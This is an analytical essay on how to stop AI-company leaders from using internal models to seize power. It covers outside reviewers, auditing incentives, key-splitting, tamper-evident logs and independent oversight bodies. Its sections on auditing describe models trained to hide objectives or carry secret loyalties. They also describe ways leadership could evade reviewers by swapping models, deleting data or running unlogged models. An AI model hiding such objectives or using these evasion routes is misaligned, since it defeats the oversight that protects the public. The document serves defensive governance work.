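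Access records are the best place to start because they narrow down which conversations the reviewer needs to read. Suppose staff have 100,000 conversations with internal models in a week, and 20 of them concern a plot to seize power. A reviewer who reads 500 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 20 (1 − (1 − 0.0002)^500). Suppose access records then show that only six people use one of the models, and that they had 400 conversations with it, including all 20. A reviewer who reads 100 of those 400 at random has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, but would still have to recognise that it concerned a plot.

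Leadership could leave a model off every list it gives the reviewer. Large models need a lot of chips, so the reviewer could use computing records to compare the chips in use with the projects listed. But this doesn't help if the reviewer needs leadership's permission to report the result.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

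| What a reviewer of leadership needs | What METR received |
|---|---|
| Logs of who asked a model for what | Data on AI usage, for estimating the speed of research |
| Records of who can use each model | The dates when models became available to most employees |
| Training data, and who approved it | Training metrics and figures on computing power |
| Unreleased models to test | Benchmark scores. METR did not ask to use the models themselves. |
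| Private interviews | About 15 interviews with staff |
| Freedom to publish | Control over its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |

These gaps show that a review can be very detailed without examining leadership. For example, the date when most employees received a model helped METR place unreleased models on a timeline, but a model that only six people use has no such date because most employees never receive it. The gaps are not a criticism of METR's work, since it was not looking for misconduct.

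Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

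Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

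Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions on the grounds that the material could help other developers go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. As Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish oversees compliance with the company's safety policy. McCandlish is also one of its co-founders, who together control a majority of its general shareholder votes.

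METR also read both versions of the risk report Anthropic issued in August. According to Brinsa, the public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

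Anthropic could make the acceleration look smaller without writing anything false, and only someone who could read the private report would have noticed. This is a good argument for having reviewers.

### Review by consent

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the company's February risk report gave inadequate evidence for its claim that automated research posed very low risk. Anthropic had even counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests. So a reviewer who needs a company's goodwill can still publicly criticise its reasoning.

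But the company decides what the reviewer looks at. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, and Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons. A reviewer looking for a secret project would want similar figures, broken down by project, and an executive hiding such a project could drop the check just as easily.

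Goodwill also affects what reviewers write. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. None of the four could veto the public report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had done so. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims, which it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and trying not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented beneath the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

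An executive planning a power grab could still welcome outside reviews, provided that no reviewer asked about his own project. He could, for example, give a review on biological weapons excellent access and benefit from the publicity. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew its evidence from Anthropic's documents, written answers and staff. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

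Access has improved since. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR has access like an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

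Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that many of them are too close to the industry to count as independent under the rules for accountants. METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, which matters more than these ties. METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but Anthropic could revoke its authority for doing so, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

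Reviewers also need a clear standard. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that auditing achieves little if the company wrote rules that are easy to pass. Anthropic adopted a separate, thinner framework to comply with California's SB 53, and Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find the company in compliance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the objection that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control.

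Misuse by leadership is easier to audit in this respect because it doesn't require a mature science of AI risk. Whether somebody used a model on 3 March with the logs switched off, for example, is a question of fact, though answering it requires a rule against switching off the logs.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own, much as Enron had with Arthur Andersen. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year test of an alternative, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system and left the others under the old one.

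The new system changed several things at once. A random draw assigned auditors to factories, so a factory could not pick a lenient auditor. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was enough to cover the work properly. In back-checks, independent engineers visited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

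Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

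Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one. Their dishonesty depended on who hired them, so replacing them with more honest auditors would have been the wrong remedy. The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the factories received all of them together. The regulator could also close factories that the auditors caught polluting, which helps explain why truthful reports led to cleaner air.

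### Verifiers, insurers and government evaluators

The most popular proposal for AI resembles Gujarat's old system. Governments would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify that developers meet safety goals. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far this idea has spread. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. A failed Californian bill, SB 813, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits.

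Supporters argue that private verifiers would understand AI better than officials do, and that competition would keep their standards current. But developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, so verifiers might compete by being lenient. The incentive to be lenient could be stronger than in Gujarat because there are so few developers. A verifier with two large clients would risk half its income by failing one of them. A state could revoke a verifier's licence for dishonest work, but only if someone repeated the work and caught the dishonesty.

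The regulator could easily add the Gujarat reforms by assigning verifiers at random, paying them from a levy on all developers, and sending a second team to repeat a random sample of their checks. Random assignment would help less in a field with only a few qualified groups whose staff know one another, so the repeat checks would matter more.

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then assess the risks, and would lose money if they were too lenient. This could work well for accidents, such as a model helping criminals break into hospitals' computers.

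Insurance is poorly suited to the risk of a power grab. Suppose a plot has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $20 billion expects to lose only $20 million a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. It might owe nothing, since California law bars insurers from covering losses that the insured causes wilfully. If the plot succeeded, there might also be nobody in a position to claim.

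The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators who work for the government inside AI companies. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, but this might not cover a model that did exactly what an executive had trained it to do. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

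Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for their pay or next contract, and the company could not end the review when it became awkward. Of the three proposals, government evaluation comes closest to solving the problem the Gujarat trial exposed. But the evaluators might answer to the president, which would leave a conflict of interest. To address this, Congress could assign a body outside the president's control, such as a state attorney general's office with technical staff, to repeat a random selection of their checks.

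### Can an audit find a secret loyalty?

Reviewers could also look for signs of misuse in the model itself. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested a version of this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers. They invented 52 preferences for this grader, such as chocolate in recipes, and added fictional documents describing them to the training data. The model learned to satisfy these preferences even when users would not want it to. They then trained it to hide this objective.

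Four teams of researchers knew only that something was wrong with a model and had three days to find out what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, partly by searching the data and partly by using tools that show which concepts are active inside the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and failed. Auditors who could only converse with the model also failed in Lamerton and Roger's 2026 experiment with narrow loyalties.

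The successful teams depended on Anthropic's honesty in giving them the real model and the data that had produced the hidden objective. An executive could delete incriminating documents before handing over the data, or give reviewers a clean model and deploy another. Reviewers can detect a swapped model by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if any number in it changes. But they need to take the fingerprint themselves on the machines that run the model.

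Later work has been less encouraging. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same model to an AI auditor they had built. The auditor found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many attempts.

A clean result from such an audit is weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. Suppose one model in 100 has a secret loyalty, and an audit finds 42% of them and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that the model has one from 1% to (0.01 × 0.58)/(0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99), or about 0.6%.

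*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, tested an AI auditor on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with tools for asking them many varied questions, so access to a model's workings is not always decisive. Results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Hidden behaviours were easier to find in models that had learned them from documents, as in the 2025 experiment, than in those that had learned them from examples of the behaviour. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviours harder still to find.

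Auditing a developer's own leaders is difficult because they could run the same audits in private and keep training the model until it passed. Technical audits are still worth doing, since they force a plotter to do more work and perhaps to involve more people. But records of who trained the model, on what data and with whose approval may be better evidence than how the model behaves in tests.

### What wider access would cost

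Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A similar attack could be disastrous if the group held the weights of an unreleased model.

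Reviewers can reduce this risk by working in the company's offices on its computers, as METR's six staff now do at Anthropic. But leadership could then see which files the reviewers open and learn what they suspect. A reviewer investigating the chief executive would want a computer that the company cannot monitor and that cannot copy anything out of the building. METR also restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can question those researchers' judgement.

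Anthropic's worry about competitors is also serious, because publishing its methods could speed up every other developer. But this is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from people who do not build AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Reviewers could also give their unredacted findings directly to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can already request outside reviews.

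Reviewers may also grow too close to the company. During the 2026 assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who didn't have the conflict to check that person's work. Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and the developers who employ most of them can pay far more than a nonprofit or a government.

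Banking shows that public employees face the same pressure. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim found that many were too deferential to the banks where they were stationed. In 2011, Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed as an examiner at Goldman Sachs, and she was fired after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied firing her for this reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

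American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they have recently supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would remove the most obvious temptation, which is to go easy on a developer that might soon hire them, but it might put off people who could otherwise move freely between evaluators and developers. Paying evaluators during the waiting year would cost little compared with what developers spend on training a model.

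## Dividing control so that no leadership holds it all

An evaluator who finds a secret project still has to persuade somebody to stop it. Another approach is to limit what leaders can do alone. Some banks split a vault's combination between two employees, so a manager cannot rob it without a partner. An AI developer could make dangerous steps, such as removing a model's safeguards, impossible without the consent of someone the chief executive does not control. This protects the public only if the company's leaders cannot take away that person's power to refuse.

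Forethought recommended several measures of this kind in April 2025. It conceded that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but thought they would still help because many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. This is plausible for an executive who drifts into misuse, but less reassuring about one who plans ahead.

### Rules on what models may do

Forethought wants developers to train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or plant a secret loyalty in a model. It also suggests that a company's AI should not help executives weaken the board's oversight of them. Laws imposing such rules would be hard to repeal but also hard to pass. Company policies are easy to adopt, but leadership can rewrite or drop them without the approval of anyone outside the company.

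Somebody also has to interpret the rules. If models follow what the people who wrote a rule privately intended, those people gain a power nobody else can see. If models defer to a committee, its members could use the models to take over. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but obedient AI systems might not. And if models interpret the text for themselves, someone may find a loophole. Forethought does not settle on any of these approaches. Its firmest advice is to test the rules on a very large number of strange cases beforehand.

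A developer and a government can change a contract between them only if both consent. But a customer with other suppliers can escape this restraint, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic because the company would not change its terms. A contract also does little to restrain a chief executive who uses the company's models himself, unless it specifically covers internal use.

### Several approvals for sensitive uses

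A developer could require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and more people for projects that use a lot of computing power. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, would also require joint approval for changes to training data and for deploying a new model.

Cryptography can enforce divided control. A company can encrypt a model's weights and split the key into five shares, so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it. If each of five independent holders has a 10% chance of being willing to help a plot, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.9%. If each also has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that fewer than three can be reached is also about 0.9%. Requiring all five shares would make a plot much harder, but about 41% of urgent, legitimate requests would fail.

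These figures depend on who holds the shares. If the chief executive controls two of the five, he needs only one of the other three, and the chance of finding a willing partner rises to 27%. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

Control of American nuclear weapons has a similar gap. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president can order a launch alone. The two-officer rule protects against a rogue officer and was never meant to restrain the president. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, then training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

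At an AI developer, at least three of the five shares would therefore have to be outside leadership's control, perhaps with a trustee, an evaluator and a state official. The weights also need protection after the holders unlock them, since whoever runs the machines might copy the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that would keep the weights in custody and suggests that countries could use it to verify promises about who has access to a model.

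### Logs that leaders cannot alter

Forethought recommends sharing usage logs with trusted outsiders so that leadership cannot quietly delete them. The outsiders do not need to read the logs, so companies can do this without exposing trade secrets. A computer can add to each log entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to three outside bodies every hour, it cannot rewrite anything older than an hour without their noticing.

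Leadership cannot take back a fingerprint it has already sent, but it could still run a model on machines that keep no logs, or stop sending fingerprints and blame a technical fault. The outside bodies would need the right to inspect the computers as soon as a fingerprint failed to arrive. Even then, the logs would only provide evidence, and somebody else would have to act on it.

### Capabilities shared with several stakeholders

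Sharing a capability prevents exclusive access but may also give it to terrorists, so Forethought varies its advice:

- Political strategy should usually be open to everyone.
- Hacking capabilities should go first to people who secure critical systems.
- Employees from several teams and outside auditors should have the best AI research capabilities, so that no small group can hide a loyalty from everyone else.
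- Few people should have weapons design, and several government bodies should supervise it.

Banning a capability for everyone is risky if the ban can be evaded, since the first person to evade it would have the capability alone.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes a simpler rule that would require companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they did. That would end long periods of exclusive access but also force companies to sell models that are not yet safe to release. Customers would share control only while the company kept serving them, and they would be far weaker than the company if it kept most of the chips.

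Publishing a model's weights is the only form of sharing that leadership cannot reverse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer gives up by doing so, including the ability to monitor use, revoke access and update safeguards. This makes publication the most credible way to share a model, but also the most dangerous if the model can design weapons.

### Critical systems from independent suppliers

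A government that buys all its military AI from one developer depends on that developer's honesty. Forethought recommends several suppliers, so that one company's secretly loyal systems would not be enough for a coup. Buying drones from five manufacturers does not provide this protection if all five designed them with the same developer's AI. Banerjee and Aarne add that officials could use models from different developers to check one another's work.

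The buyer decides how many suppliers to use, so a developer's chief executive cannot reverse this measure, but a head of state could by giving every contract to a friendly company. Forethought therefore proposes dividing command as well. Different officers would control separate groups of autonomous weapons, or several people would have to approve orders to a large group, possibly with a court able to veto them.

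### What protects an independent agency

Many democracies have experience protecting officials from the leaders above them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, applies that experience to groups such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership. He proposes that the board approve appointments, protect members from dismissal, and pay for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.

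His main model is the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. It funds itself with interest on the securities it owns, so politicians cannot cut its budget to punish it. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, with one ending every two years. A president who filled only those vacancies would need about seven years to appoint a majority. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, serve one-year terms.

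A president can dismiss a Federal Reserve governor only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Supreme Court's 5–4 decision upholding this protection. The president must first give the governor notice and a chance to respond, and a court can keep the governor in office while the case continues. The inspectors general whom Trump dismissed in 2025 lacked that last protection.

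The Court's ruling against similar protection at the Federal Trade Commission rested on the president's executive power. That reasoning does not apply to a private company, which could give its safety staff protections that Congress probably cannot give a new AI regulator.

| Protection | What a company can do itself | What needs law |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Write into its charter that an outside trustee must approve the dismissal | Penalties for cutting off the person's access during a dispute |
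| Separate funding | Pay several years' budget to an independent trustee in advance | A levy on every developer |
| Fixed terms | Write long, staggered terms into its charter | A public body that fills seats the company leaves empty |
| Several approvals | Give shares of the key to outsiders by contract | Criminal penalties for bypassing them |

An employment contract is the weakest of these tools. Courts rarely make an employer keep someone it wants to dismiss and usually award money instead, so a chief executive could remove a safety officer and pay the damages. A charter is stronger because a court can invalidate a dismissal that breaches it. The company can still amend its charter, so the trustee would also need a veto over amendments.

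Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence over an agency. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party, though both could stop an agency acting quickly or at all. Such rules can also backfire. When Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and could not decide cases for most of that year. An AI developer should therefore design its rules so that an empty seat blocks access to the dangerous model but not efforts to stop its use.

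### Suppliers, investors and rivals as counterweights

Some outsiders already have power over AI developers that nobody designed as a check. In May 2026, Anthropic leased Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 220,000 chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns a rival developer. Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract includes this right. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

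A supplier that can switch off the chips has a powerful check on Anthropic's leaders, who cannot easily take that power back. But here a competitor's chief executive would hold it, and could also use it to cripple a rival. The lease later turned out to last only 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

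Anthropic also rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others (Morningstar, *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*). This makes it less dependent on any one supplier, but means that no single supplier could stop a rogue chief executive. Suppliers would have a lot to lose by trying, since *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future computing and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. A supplier may also see how many chips a customer is using without knowing what for. Google and SpaceX own large data centres, so an outside supplier could do even less to restrain their leaders.

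Investors' conditions mostly concern money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. An investor could in principle make the same sum conditional on outside control of the logs, which would give leadership a strong reason to accept that control. Shareholder voting is a less promising way to divide control, since the founders hold a majority of general votes. Rijo also reports that two charities have irrevocably given Anthropic's chief executive the right to vote their shares, so giving shares away does not necessarily spread power.

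Cotra doubts that anyone could keep rival developers evenly matched enough to check one another, and points out that a closer race leaves them less time to make their models safe. Rivals might help more if an army or ministry used models from several developers to monitor one another. This works only while no developer is far enough ahead to deceive the others' models.

### Shared and multinational ownership

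Countries could go further and own a frontier developer jointly. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented to the bombing of Japan in July 1945. But it had no physical control over the weapons or the factories, which were American, so it had little to bargain with once the United States changed its mind. Congress barred the sharing of atomic secrets with other countries in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

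Urenco, which enriches uranium, has lasted longer. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under a 1970 treaty, and a committee of the three governments supervises it. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and German energy companies own the rest. Each country has its own enrichment plant, so none can seize the whole business by taking one site. An AI developer could likewise spread its chips and the shares of its key across several countries.

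Joint ownership could still make a power grab easier if it replaced several competing developers with one. Forethought warns that outsiders would struggle to check a single project's models for secret loyalties, because they would understand the technology less well than its developers. It prefers to avoid such a project unless other dangers make it necessary. If one goes ahead, Forethought wants several organisations to sell access to the models, and it wants courts, legislators and, ideally, allied countries to oversee the work.

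Governments could instead share control of the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that if chips can be slowed down or disabled remotely, doing so should require several countries' approval. Otherwise, the country or company that controls the switch would gain the kind of power the system was meant to limit. Even allies might refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could turn off.

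### Why five checks may be little better than one

Suppose a developer has five checks, each of which would catch half of all attempted power grabs. If the checks fail independently, only about 3% of attempts (0.5^5) would get past all five.

Now suppose that 40% of the time the chief executive controls the appointments to all five, and that this disables every one of them. The share of attempts they miss is

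0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5^5 ≈ 0.42.

The five checks now miss about 42% of attempts, hardly better than the 50% that a single independent check would miss. Adding a sixth check that the chief executive can disable in the same way lowers the figure only to 41%. If he cannot appoint the sixth check's members, and it also catches half of attempts, the figure falls to 21% instead. Keeping the original five checks but halving the chance that he controls the appointments lowers it to about 23%.

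Nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI developer, but shared weaknesses are easy to find. A board, an audit team and an outside evaluator may all rely on the same logs. Several keyholders may own shares in the company, or use its computers to talk to one another. A developer that wants to show it has divided control could publish who appoints, pays and provides information to the people running each check. If the chief executive's office has one of these roles in every check, the number of checks is weak evidence that control is divided.

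### The costs

Divided control slows a company down in emergencies. If hackers are stealing a model, engineers cannot wait for three people in different countries to agree on a response. One solution is to require several keyholders to approve a dangerous use of a model but let any one of them stop it. However, a single keyholder could then abuse the power to stop a model or use it by mistake. If each of five keyholders wrongly shuts down a model once every two years, the company will have two or three wrongful shutdowns a year.

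Keyholders, like outside evaluators, are targets for spies. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch company working for Urenco's Dutch partner, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A stolen model would be easier to copy than a centrifuge. Outsiders should therefore hold only shares of a key or fingerprints of logs, unless they can't do their job without the weights themselves.

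Banerjee and Aarne recommend separating the teams that filter training data, so that no insider understands the whole process. They acknowledge that this reduces productivity and concentrates power among the few who do understand it. This separation also leaves fewer engineers who could recognise a plot and report it.

Finally, people may check less carefully when they share responsibility. Suppose each of five approvers would catch half of bad requests when working alone, but only a fifth when four colleagues are also checking. Together they would miss 33% of bad requests, compared with 3% if each checked as carefully as they would alone. They can also blame one another afterwards. Requiring each approver to record a separate reason before seeing anyone else's decision would reduce both problems, though it would slow every approval.
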